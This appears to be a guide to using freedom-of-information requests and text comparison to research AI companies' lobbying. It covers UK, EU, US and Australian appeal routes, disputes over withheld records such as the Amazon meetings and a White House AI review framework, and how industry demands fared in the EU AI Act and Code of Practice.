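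In September 2024, Amazon Web Services announced plans to invest £8 billion in the UK. Someone asked DSIT for the attendees, agendas, minutes and correspondence from ministers' meetings with Amazon about it. The department released part of what it held. On 5 December 2025, the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025) upheld its refusal to release the rest under sections 36 and 43. (ICO summaries describe this as "not upheld", which refers to the complaint.)

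The published summary gives only the outcome, but DSIT set out its arguments in *Ministerial meetings with Amazon Web Services* (October 2024), a reply to what appears to be the same request. DSIT accepted that disclosure would help the public hold ministers accountable, understand which issues they discussed with companies, and see how they were attracting investment.

DSIT gave three arguments for secrecy. New ministers needed candid briefings from officials, who might hold back if the briefings became public. Companies also needed to speak freely in early meetings about their concerns and any government support they wanted. And releasing commercially sensitive information could harm Amazon's ability to invest and make companies less open with ministers.

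The argument about briefings is reasonable, because an official should be able to warn a minister that a company's promises look exaggerated. The argument about companies' concerns is less convincing. It would protect a request for government help because the company would prefer to make it in private, but the public has a strong interest in knowing about such requests. DSIT's argument about new ministers also stops applying after a time. The ICO assesses the public interest as it stood when the department answered, so the refusal could be right for 2024 and still be wrong for a new request today.

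DSIT withheld some material but released summaries of two meetings, some emails and both agendas. The agenda for 3 September 2024 lists "Frontier AI Safety Legislation" among the policy issues to discuss "if raised". This shows that officials prepared Kyle to discuss the planned AI law with Amazon, but not that anyone mentioned it. A researcher could check the released summary to see whether anyone did.

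The Treasury received a similar request about the same investment and relied on section 35 instead of section 36. In January, the ICO's *HM Treasury* (2026) accepted the Treasury's use of sections 35 and 43. Although the requester lost the case, the Treasury had released more documents after the requester asked it to reconsider, and again during the ICO's investigation.

Departments sometimes lose on part of a case. The ICO's *Department for Business & Trade (DBT)* (2025) concerns a minister's meetings with Anduril, a company that makes AI-enabled weapons. The ICO accepted the exemptions for confidence, commercial interests and personal data but upheld the complaint about section 35, which the department had used to protect the workings of the minister's office.

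### When secrecy is justified

Confidentiality is easiest to defend for safety information. In March 2026, Australian officials prepared an agenda, included in FOI 300438, for a technical meeting with Anthropic. It covers how the company tests its models for misuse and how it would report a public safety crisis. The department removed the title of one 15-minute item on security grounds. If Anthropic expected its descriptions of dangerous weaknesses to become public, it would probably share less, and governments that rely on voluntary cooperation couldn't force it to share more. Publishing the weaknesses could also help attackers.

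Companies also have real trade secrets, such as the price they would pay for electricity or the location of an unannounced data centre, but these often lose their value quickly. The industry department's February brief mentions that the UK was about to announce that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined a safety research project, and warns that this was not yet public. The department could release the passage after the announcement without harm.

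The argument that officials won't write candid advice if it might become public is also weaker than departments suggest. The Treasury's brief frankly disputes Anthropic's view that US copyright law on AI training is settled, yet the Treasury released it within months. One brief can't show that officials never hold back, but it shows that departments can release some frank advice while withholding more sensitive passages.

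None of these grounds for withholding works well for a routine lobbying letter. The company wrote it, so it contains no advice from officials. The company usually uses it to argue for changing a rule, and may already have made the same arguments in public. If the letter also includes test results or prices, the department can remove those and release the rest.

Departments may still argue that companies will stop writing to them if their letters become public. Germany provides some evidence against this, since large technology companies continue to send position papers there even though its register publishes them. But the companies may have moved their most sensitive requests to phone calls, which the register wouldn't show.

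A British tribunal has also rejected the argument that disclosure would damage trust, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Tribunal orders disclosure of information on meetings between minister and private companies*. The government had refused to release records of a minister's meetings with companies including Shell and Tata Steel, partly on the grounds that losing their trust would discourage companies from sharing information. The ICO agreed, but the tribunal ordered the government to release the records within 35 working days. The case fell under the Environmental Information Regulations, which presume in favour of disclosure, so it doesn't settle how the FOI act applies. The regulations could still help researchers studying AI, because records about data centres' energy and water use may count as environmental information.

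Listing each type of document separately in a request also makes it harder for a department to apply one argument to everything.

### Records that never existed

A requester can appeal for the release of a withheld record, but an appeal can't produce minutes that nobody took. The Danish ministry's response therefore raises a question about record-keeping. It would be wrong to describe it as a refusal to release minutes, even though the two can look the same to someone who just wants to know what a company said.

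Readers can usually learn something about the records a government withholds. FOI 300524 includes three blank pages marked as Document 4, with section 47(1)(b) printed on each. A reader can tell that the document exists, how long it is and that the department thinks it has commercial value. An email in the same release lists an attachment whose file name contains "Anthropic meeting" and "CABINET". A researcher could request that file by name, although the department would probably claim the cabinet exemption. Australian decision letters can also include a schedule that describes each document and gives the grounds for withholding it.

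Sometimes a public body refuses to confirm whether a record exists. In *HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC)* (2025), the ICO accepted this response to a request about any settlement agreement between the UK tax authority and Amazon, because another law prohibited HMRC from disclosing the information. Researchers cannot infer from such a reply whether there was a settlement.

If one department took no notes of a meeting, another might have. The chancellor joined Kyle at the September 2024 meeting with Amazon Web Services, for example, so the Treasury may have made its own record.

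## Delays, appeals and lawsuits

A document released after a government has settled a rule can still be useful to historians, but it comes too late to use in the debate over the rule. Experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice in under a year, so if someone had asked the Commission for a company's comments on the first draft and obtained them on appeal a year later, the code would already have been final.

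Documents released after a rule is made can still be useful if the government reopens it, as the EU did when it amended the AI Act in 2026. Delays aren't always deliberate, since officials may have to consult the company that wrote a letter or answer hundreds of other requests. Whatever the cause, delay benefits anyone who wants to keep a document out of the debate.

### Appeal routes

In all four jurisdictions, a requester can ask the public body to reconsider, take the case to an outside body, and go to a tribunal or court.

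| Law | Reconsideration by the same body | Outside review | Tribunal or court |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Internal review, which should take 20 working days and at most 40 | The ICO can order release; often takes months | First-tier Tribunal, within 28 days of the ICO's decision |
| EU | "Confirmatory application" within 15 working days; the answer is due in 15 more, or 30 with an extension | The European Ombudsman can only recommend release; aims to decide within 40 working days | General Court, within two months of the final refusal; usually takes over a year |
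| US (federal) | Appeal to the agency, which must allow at least 90 days for filing and answer in 20 working days | The Office of Government Information Services mediates but can't order release | Federal district court; takes from months to several years |
| Australia (federal) | Internal review within 30 days; the decision is due in 30 more | The Information Commissioner can order release; takes seven months on average | Administrative Review Tribunal, within 28 days of the commissioner's decision |

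A requester who gets no reply can use these routes too. In Australia, the law treats a missed deadline as a refusal, so the requester can go straight to the Information Commissioner. In the EU, the requester can file a confirmatory application, and in the US, they can sue. In the UK, the ICO can order a late department to reply, but the reply may be a refusal, which starts the process again.

The steps before a tribunal or court are free, and so is the British tribunal, where many people argue their own cases. The EU's General Court requires a lawyer, and the loser normally pays the other side's costs. American courts can make the government pay a successful requester's legal fees, which helps non-profit groups sue.

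Official time limits are a poor guide to how long an appeal takes. In the dispute over Amazon's £8 billion investment, about 14 months seem to have passed between DSIT's refusal in October 2024 and the ICO's decision in December 2025.

Average review times can also mislead. According to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the reviews it finished in the year to June 2026 took 7.0 months on average, down from 13.5 months in 2024–25. But 71% took less than four months and 17% took more than a year. Only 7% took between six months and a year, so few requesters waited close to the average time. The average also leaves out unfinished reviews. On 30 June, 2,413 were still open, 1,021 of them over a year old. The office received 817 applications in the last quarter and finished 500 reviews, so the queue was growing.

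Appeals often work. The Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of the Freedom of Information Act 1982 by Selected Entities* (2026) examined three departments. Their internal reviews led to the release of more information in 24% of cases, and reviews by the Information Commissioner did so in 54%. In Scotland, which has its own FOI law, only 1% of requests reached the commissioner in 2025–26, but 77% of the commissioner's decisions wholly or partly favoured the requester, according to the Scottish Information Commissioner's *Open Update* (2026). These rates suggest that a researcher with a good argument shouldn't stop at the first refusal. They don't mean that most refusals are wrong, because people probably appeal when they have a strong case.

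Winning an appeal may take longer in future. Appeals to the Scottish commissioner rose by 83% in a year, from 593 to 1,084, and the commissioner attributes part of the increase to people using AI to prepare them.

### Performance in Australia

Australian agencies granted 81% of FOI requests in full in 2006–07, the last full financial year of John Howard's government. By 2023–24 the share had fallen to 21%, according to *The price of freedom* (Browne and Predavec, 2025), a report by the Australia Institute, a think tank that campaigns for more open government. The audit office gives the same figure for 2024–25.

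Some of the fall may come from changes in what the figures measure. The OAIC now defines granting a request "in full" more strictly, although the decline began before that change. The figures also combine requests for people's own files with requests for policy documents, so a change in the mix would affect the total. But outright refusals rose from 4% to 24% over the same period, which a stricter definition of "in full" can't explain.

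Most of the other requests now end in partial release, which rose from 15% to 55%. Browne and Predavec argue that partial releases are often so redacted that they are useless. Some are, but the briefings on Anthropic's meetings with Australian ministers were partial releases and contained a lot of useful information.

The average request took 13 staff hours in 2006–07 and 51 in 2023–24. Browne and Predavec think staff are probably spending the extra time delaying and denying requests. Their data don't show how staff spent the hours, though, and officials today also have far more emails to search.

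The audit is more relevant to AI research because it excludes requests for people's own files. It covered 1,111 requests that were active in 2024 at the Treasury, the infrastructure department and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The auditors, who tested a sample of these, found that:

- Applicants received at least some documents in 43% of cases.
- Departments extended the deadline in 63% of cases, and still missed it in 28% or 29% (the report gives both figures).
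- In 79% of cases, departments lacked the evidence that their own rules required to show they had searched properly.
- In 19% of cases, the outcome that the department reported to the OAIC differed from the one it gave the applicant.

Because of the missing search records, the department may be unable to show that it looked for a document it says doesn't exist. The reporting errors also cast some doubt on the national figures, which rely on what agencies report to the OAIC.

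Disclosure logs can also be out of date. The OAIC (2026) reviewed 30 agencies and found that 20 had failed to publish released documents within the required ten working days. A researcher who finds nothing in a log could ask the agency whether it has released anything it hasn't posted yet.

### The FOI Amendment Bill 2025

The Australian government responded to these costs with the bill containing the 40-hour cap, below the 51 hours the average request already took. A few huge requests may have raised that average, but the cap could still have blocked many ordinary requests for policy documents.

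The bill would also have widened the exemption for cabinet documents. The royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful scheme for recovering welfare debts, had recommended repealing that exemption. The bill's application fees would have recovered little of the FOI system's $86 million cost. Browne and Predavec estimate that a $50 fee would have raised less than $500,000 a year.

The Australian government introduced the *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* on 3 September 2025, and the House of Representatives passed it on 6 November (Parliament of Australia, 2025). The Senate removed the bill from its agenda on 5 March 2026 at the government's request. Independents, Liberals and Greens had planned to defeat it the following week (Justice and Equity Centre, *The Albanese Government kills off its own FOI secrecy bill*).

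Delay also affected the debate on this bill. In September 2025, the Australia Institute requested documents about the proposed changes. The Attorney-General's Department released them 150 days later, after the House had voted. According to the Australia Institute's *Doubling down on secrecy*, the department then waited to add them to its disclosure log until one minute before a Senate hearing where senators could have questioned its officials about them.

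The institute made another FOI request to find out why. It obtained an internal message in which the FOI team asked the web team to delay publication "due to estimates", meaning the hearings. The institute concludes that the department wanted to avoid scrutiny. The department had already sent the documents to the applicants, so little work remained, which makes it less likely that staff were simply too busy preparing for the hearing. Requesting records of how a department handled an earlier request is an easy way to investigate a suspicious delay.

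### Performance elsewhere

From January to March 2026, UK government bodies answered 89% of requests within the deadline or a permitted extension, up from 76% a year earlier, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). Of the requests where they could decide whether to release the information, they granted 37% in full and refused 32% in full. The gap between this 37% and Australia's 21% doesn't prove that British departments are more open about policy, because the two countries count different kinds of request.

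The European Commission says it releases documents in nearly 80% of cases, according to The Irish Times' *The European Commission does not want you to read this article*. Australia's figure for 2024–25 is 75%, which is comparable if the Commission's figure includes partial releases. The Commission's figure doesn't show how late the documents were or how much of their text was redacted. The article also gives a total of about 700 requests a year, but the Commission's annual reports from the early 2020s show more than 7,000, so 700 may be a monthly figure.

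*Commission buries Gaza audits as EU top court faces transparency backlash* (Nielsen, Sánchez Nicolás and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of Brussels reporters that received 35 responses. Of the respondents, 80% said that replies to records requests took between one and three months, and 53% said that they had sometimes or often abandoned a request. The sample is small, and reporters with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond. But one respondent said that documents become less interesting to report on when they arrive long after the event, and this applies to any researcher.

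In fiscal 2025, the US federal government received a record 1.7 million FOI requests, and its backlog of unanswered requests also reached a record high. The Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. The legal deadline is normally 20 working days. Other departments' averages may differ. Many reporters now use FOI only for projects with long deadlines, such as books, according to the same article.

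### The letters to Commissioner Virkkunen

Henna Virkkunen became the European commissioner for technology in December 2024, and large American companies wrote to her within weeks. The Irish Times asked the Commission for her correspondence with executives of Meta, Google and Amazon. On 6 May 2025, Roberto Viola, the top official in her department, refused, arguing that the letters contained the companies' views and that releasing them could "undermine their commercial interests".

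The newspaper appealed, and the Commission released the letters about a year after the original request. One of the letters is dated 20 December 2024, so the release can't have come much before the end of 2025. If the newspaper appealed on time, the Commission should have answered by about mid-July 2025, so its answer seems to have come about five months late.

The most substantial letter, sent by email, came from Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist. He saw a "growing disconnect" between European leaders' hopes that AI would help their economies and the slow approach of regulators, and complained that regulatory delays meant Europeans got AI technology much later than people elsewhere. Kent Walker of Google said the company was "deeply committed" to Europe and mentioned its investment of more than €4.5 billion in a data centre in Finland, Virkkunen's home country. He also wanted to discuss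 the EU's laws on online content and digital competition. A letter on behalf of Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expressed hope of contributing to the EU's competitiveness and AI development.

Nothing in these passages looks like a trade secret. Meta had made much the same argument in an open letter in September 2024, and companies usually announce large investments themselves. Viola's reasoning would also cover almost any lobbying letter, since such letters contain a company's views. The letters are modest evidence of influence, because the published passages contain general arguments and no proposed wording for a rule.

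The timing of the letters' release mattered more than their content. While they were secret, the Commission received the final Code of Practice and proposed the amendments that delayed parts of the AI Act. The letters came out too late for the debate over the code, but people could still cite them in the debate over the amendments, which had not yet become law.

### Protect Democracy v. Office of the National Cyber Director

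In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework with AI companies for reviewing their most capable models before release. The government could have a model to itself for up to 30 days, and selected "trusted partners" would also get early access. The news site TNW reported that an earlier plan called for a mandatory 90-day review. On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but refused to describe its contents. The official also indicated that the framework was unclassified, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026).

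Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, sent FOI requests on 7 August to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The group asked for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies involved, along with similar information about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse that works with AI companies to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

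The group also asked for expedited processing, which moves an urgent request ahead of others. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office said the same day that the request had to be submitted another way, so its response period began only when the group resent it on 25 August. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau didn't reply within the ten days that US law allows for a decision on expedited processing.

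Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, three days before the ordinary deadline for three of the four bodies. It could sue that early because the law lets requesters sue separately over a failure to expedite. The group asked the court to order a complete search by 15 September and the release of all non-exempt records by 30 September.

It was in a hurry for two main reasons. Legal protections that GOLD EAGLE relied on were due to expire on 30 September, and Congress was debating whether to extend them. AI companies were also releasing new models every few weeks or months, so the government could apply the secret rules several times before an ordinary lawsuit ended. The following week, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

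On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October, ONCD answered for all four bodies, which had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite a September agreement between the two sides. No court had ruled on the exemptions by early November, and no ruling has been reported since.

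### What the index revealed

The government's letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal grounds for withholding it. The index is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 case in which a federal appeals court required such a list so that requesters and judges could test an agency's claims.

The first record is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026. The government cited national security, another statute and the exemption for internal deliberation. Two of these claims look open to challenge. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but the official quoted in August indicated that the framework wasn't classified. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been wrong. The deliberation exemption covers internal discussions, but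 the White House invited selected companies to review the framework on 4 August, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). The companies may have seen a different version, though, and a judge could compare the two.

The second record is a 24 May draft of Trump's executive order, which he signed nine days later. It includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government identified this draft as its record of the legal authority for both programmes. The index doesn't list a separate legal opinion, so either nobody wrote one or the search didn't find it.

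The other 28 records are mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The government says it withheld the records because the names come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to ONCD. It therefore seems to have approved partners from among the AI companies' own customers. The index doesn't show whether officials rejected any names, so we can't tell from it how much control the companies had.

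The index doesn't describe any record as containing GOLD EAGLE's terms, although Protect Democracy specifically asked for them. A requester could follow up by asking whether the terms exist and which body holds them.

Even complete success in this case would leave a gap for research on lobbying, because the request covers the rules and participants but not the companies' comments on earlier drafts. To learn why a mandatory 90-day review became a voluntary 30-day one, a researcher would need those drafts and the companies' emails about them as well as the framework's final text.

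### Working around delay

The best way to deal with delays is to start early. A British department can take 40 working days to answer a request if it needs to weigh the public interest, and another 40 for an internal review, so about four months can pass before the ICO receives the case. Anyone who wants a document before a parliamentary vote should count back from the vote and send the request as soon as the relevant meeting becomes public.

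Researchers can also split a request into stages. The first might ask only for the minutes of one meeting and the company's paper, which officials can find quickly, and the second for the emails. If the second is delayed, the researcher already has something to publish. In the UK, the cost limit can still apply to all the stages together, so the most important documents belong in the first. In any country, a requester whose large request has stalled can offer to accept the documents that are easiest to provide now and the rest later.

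Requests sent to several bodies at once each have their own deadline, and the bodies sometimes redact different things, as happened with the Australian briefings on Anthropic. But Protect Democracy contacted four bodies and received a single joint refusal. Parallel requests are more likely to succeed when the bodies answer to different governments. For example, The Irish Times reports that Meta has pressed the Irish government to argue for weaker EU rules on technology and data protection. Someone studying that campaign could request records under Irish FOI law while waiting for the Commission to reply.

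Expedited processing is mainly an American option. Unless someone's life or safety is at risk, a requester generally has to show that spreading information is their main activity and that the public urgently needs to know about something the government is doing. Journalists can usually meet the first condition, and courts have accepted that Protect Democracy does too. Urgency is easier to prove when there is a fixed date, such as a vote or the expiry of a law. Protect Democracy cites cases in which courts ordered fast action on requests about the census, a presidential impeachment and visitors to the White House before an election, but concedes that such orders are uncommon. The other three jurisdictions have no equivalent general right, but a requester can still explain the deadline and ask officials to meet it.

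Asking the other party to a correspondence can also help. If one public body wrote to another, both should have the letter, and the recipient may respond faster or be less protective of it. FOI laws don't normally apply to companies, but a researcher can still ask one for a copy of its letter. Some will agree, especially if the letter repeats what they say in public. If a company confirms in writing that it doesn't object to release, officials will find it much harder to argue that withholding the letter protects the company's commercial interests.

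## Tracing industry positions into the text of EU rules

Once a researcher has a lobby paper, they can check whether the rule changed in the way the company wanted. The EU is a good place to do this because its institutions write several drafts of each law, and many become public. Comparing texts can show that a company got what it asked for, but not that it caused the change.

### The comparison, step by step

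1. Collect the lobby papers and every available draft of the rule, including those in the middle. Some drafts come marked up. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is one of the compromise texts that member states' governments discussed while they were amending the AI Act. Bold type shows additions to the Commission's proposal, strikethrough shows deletions, and underlining shows what changed since the previous compromise. The text also gives the previous draft's reference number, which makes it easy to request.

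2. Split each paper into separate demands. A paper that asks for a delay, an exemption and a new definition makes three demands. Statements such as "rules should support innovation" are too vague to count, since almost any text could satisfy them.

3. Record when the company sent each demand, and to whom. A paper can't have shaped a draft that officials had already finished, and a paper for a national ministry may never have reached the Commission.

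4. Mark whether the next draft met the demand fully, partly or not at all. Checking each draft matters because a company can win a change in one version and lose it in the next. Two people should do the marking separately, because "partly" is a matter of judgement.

5. Do the same for groups that wanted something different, including those that wanted no change. Someone who reads only industry's papers can only find matches with industry.

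### Preference attainment

Political scientists use the term preference attainment for the share of an actor's demands that the outcome meets. A simple version counts a partly met demand as half:

attainment = (demands met + ½ × demands partly met) ÷ all demands

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Group | Demands | Met | Partly met | Not met | Attainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | (4 + 1) ÷ 8 = 62.5% |
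| Civil society | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | (1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 40% |

Industry did better, but the size of its lead depends on which demands the researcher counts. Suppose two of industry's four successes were already in the draft when industry asked for them. Without those two, industry has six demands and a score of 50%, so its lead shrinks from 22.5 percentage points to 10.

The formula also weights every demand equally, so a company that wins five small wording changes but fails to get itself exempted from the law would score 83%. A group that asks for more than it expects to get will score lower than one that asks only for what officials are likely to accept. A group that defends the existing text deserves credit when nothing changes, but this is easy to forget because there is no edit to find.

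The score is therefore most useful for comparing groups that lobbied on the same text, as long as the researcher publishes the list of demands along with the percentages.

### OpenAI's white paper and the AI Act

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, the employees were worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. A Commission source told TIME reporter Billy Perrigo that the employees didn't explain what good regulation would look like. In September, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper explaining what it thought good regulation would look like. TIME obtained the record and the white paper through freedom of information requests.

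The copy of the OpenAI paper in circulation has a Commission reference dated 11 May 2023, eight months after the company sent it. Using that date would wrongly place the paper after the launch of ChatGPT. The drafts that OpenAI discusses in the paper, from April to July 2022, are a better indication of when it was written.

In the paper, OpenAI objected mainly to a clause on general-purpose systems in a June 2022 draft. The clause let a provider avoid the high-risk duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI argued that this would encourage providers to "turn a blind eye to potential risks", since a company that looked for misuse would find reasons to expect it. OpenAI wanted to exempt providers that ruled out high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable steps against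 it. The criticism is good, but the proposed exemption would also have suited OpenAI, which believed it already qualified.

The table compares the paper's five main demands with the law that the EU adopted, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

| What OpenAI wanted | What the 2024 law does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An exemption for general-purpose systems whose providers rule out high-risk uses and act against misuse | Has no such exemption, but doesn't make these systems high-risk by default; gives general-purpose models separate duties | Partly met |
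| No high-risk label for systems just because they generate realistic text or video; transparency rules instead | Has no such label; requires providers to mark AI-generated content | Met |
| No new assessment after a change that makes a system safer | Has no exemption for safety changes, only for changes planned in the original assessment | Not met |
| Narrower high-risk categories for education and employment | Keeps broad categories, but exempts some systems that don't materially influence decisions | Partly met |
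| A power for the Commission to remove uses from the high-risk list | Includes the power | Met |

OpenAI's preference attainment is 60% by the formula above. It would be 40% if only full successes counted, and 80% if partial successes counted as full. The last demand inflates all three figures, because the Czech government, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, had proposed that power two months before OpenAI endorsed it. Without that demand, OpenAI's preference attainment is 50%, or 25% and 75% under the two alternative counts.

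The middle drafts make OpenAI look less successful. In December 2022, three months after receiving the white paper, the Council adopted a negotiating position that still contained the clause about "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. The clause disappeared later, when legislators replaced the whole approach with separate rules for general-purpose models. By then they had a strong new reason to reconsider, because ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and its popularity had surprised them, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. Google and Microsoft had also been arguing that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put AI to a high-risk use rather than on those that build general-purpose systems, so even if lobbying explains the change, it can't all be attributed to OpenAI.

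The evidence is better for the exemption in education and employment. OpenAI had complained that the draft could cover a tool that helps someone write a job advert or exam questions. Legislators later added an exemption that "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI", according to Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now. But the legislators didn't use OpenAI's wording, and the final list of high-risk uses in education is longer than the one OpenAI proposed.

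The result also depends on which text the researcher uses as the starting point. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose AI, so the final law is a defeat for the companies that build it when compared with that proposal, but a partial victory when compared with the 2022 drafts that could have made their systems high-risk. A researcher should choose the starting point before marking the demands and explain the choice.

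Perrigo's June 2023 article reported that OpenAI's proposals had made it into the "final text" of the law. That text was the European Parliament's negotiating position, and talks with the Council continued until December. The later text also left out the high-risk label for generative AI that OpenAI had opposed, which supports the article's finding on that point. But the label came from a draft report for two parliamentary committees, and many amendments at that stage fail without any company lobbying against them.

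OpenAI told TIME that it provided the paper "at the request of policymakers", but a company invited to give its views can still ask for lighter duties.

### The Code of Practice

Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the Commission appointed 13 experts to draft the Code and that about 1,000 participants could comment. The drafts are useful for text comparison because they changed quickly and publicly. The lobby papers are harder to find. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, relies on interviews with insiders and on confidential papers that Google and Microsoft gave to member states. The investigators write that they have "seen" the papers but don't explain how they got them, so readers can't tell whether someone leaked them or a government released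 them.

The strongest match between industry requests and the text concerns discrimination. The second draft required providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks on one list, and included a second list of additional risks for them to consider. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the mandatory list to the optional one. The third draft, in March 2025, made this change. Providers now had to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

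Corporate Europe Observatory concludes from the identical wording that the two companies coordinated. That is likely, but they could also have copied a trade association's template without speaking to each other. Either way, the wording shows that the two papers aren't independent, so a researcher who counts them as separate demands would exaggerate how many people had come to the same view.

The match still doesn't prove that the papers changed the drafters' minds. The companies argued, with some justification, that the Code went further than the AI Act. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and a simple hiring tool can discriminate without them. But the Act's introductory text also mentions harmful bias and discrimination in discussing systemic risks. The drafters could have defended either version, which makes it more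 plausible that lobbying decided which one they chose.

The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, took a position between those of the second and third drafts. It lists four risks that providers of the most powerful models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, so Google and Microsoft kept most of what they had gained. But providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and the Code gives non-discrimination as an example of what to consider.

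The copyright measures changed in a similar way. Google and Microsoft had complained that the drafts would make them prove they were complying with copyright law. The second draft expected companies to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others. The third draft asked only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about those datasets, and the final Code dropped the measure entirely. But where the third draft asked for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output, the final Code commits companies to technical safeguards against it. Both of these final changes came after the third draft, so a comparison that stopped there would miss them.

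Google and Microsoft signed the Code. Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper and refused to sign, so it evidently didn't get enough of what it wanted.

#### Who got into the room

The companies also had meetings that others didn't. The Commission's AI Office invited model providers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 15 American companies were invited, nearly half the total, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some European developers, such as Mistral AI, were also invited.

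About 350 other organisations could attend only the general meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office would normally consider the ten most popular. They couldn't unmute themselves or post comments, only react with emojis. According to the group's sources, the AI Office had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops but never did. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when officials said only minor changes were still possible.

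Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the AI Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society. Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" developers. Other organisations did outnumber developers, but the count doesn't show how much time each side had with the drafters.

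The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet that nobody received "structural favouring" and that all participants could take part "through the same channels". His account is hard to reconcile with workshops open only to model providers, though it may fairly describe the written feedback.

The missing minutes leave a gap in the comparison, because a company could have made a demand in a workshop without putting it in a paper. External consultants also reviewed or summarised some of the written feedback for the AI Office, according to the group's sources. One of the firms, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award. There is no evidence that Wavestone distorted anything, but a researcher should request the summaries as well as the original comments. The feedback forms that Mateus Carvalho requested from the AI Office would be even more useful, because they could show what every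 kind of participant asked for.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One part would change the AI Act and another would change data protection and privacy law. Two months later, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) set eight of the proposed changes beside quotations from lobby papers.

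The sources are unusually easy to check. Every paper the groups quote on the AI Act came from the Commission's public consultation, where anyone can download it. Some of the papers on data protection came from Germany's lobbying register. Corporate Europe Observatory posted a few others, including a letter from the lobby group Dot Europe to the Danish government, on its own website without explaining how it got them.

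Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI part on 7 May 2026. Insurance Journal's *EU Countries, Lawmakers Clinch Provisional Deal on Watered-Down AI Rules* (2026) reported that critics saw the deal as Europe "caving to Big Tech". Researchers can now trace the groups' three AI Act examples through to the resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Issue | What industry asked for | Commission's proposal | Final law |
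|---|---|---|---|
| Registering systems that a company has judged not to be high-risk | Dot Europe: no registration. DIGITALEUROPE: no registration of any AI system | No registration of these systems | Registration stays, with less information |
| Start of the high-risk duties | The lobby group CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE: at least 12 months after standards or similar guidance. Meta: pause the whole Act | Start linked to standards and guidance, with final deadlines | Fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 |
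| Using sensitive personal data to detect bias | Google and the Information Technology Industry Council: allow it for all AI systems and general-purpose models | Allowed more widely where "necessary" | Allowed more widely where "strictly necessary", with safeguards |

#### Registration

Registration is the clearest example of a change that industry won and then largely lost. The AI Act lets a company decide that its system isn't high-risk even though it is used in a sensitive area such as hiring, but the company must then register the system in a public database. Dot Europe asked the Commission to remove that duty, and the Commission proposed exactly that. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, wanted to abolish the database, so the groups are wrong to describe the proposal as "completely in line" with both positions.

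Legislators then kept the duty to register but shortened the form. In the law's introductory text, they called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Researchers who compared the lobby papers only with the proposal would conclude that Dot Europe had succeeded completely, but they would find only a small success if they used the final law.

#### Delay

Industry got more of what it wanted on timing. High-risk duties for uses such as employment will start 16 months later than planned. CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE had requested a guaranteed period after the standards were ready, but the new dates are fixed, so companies will have to comply without that period if the standards are very late. Meta did not get what it demanded, since enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule.

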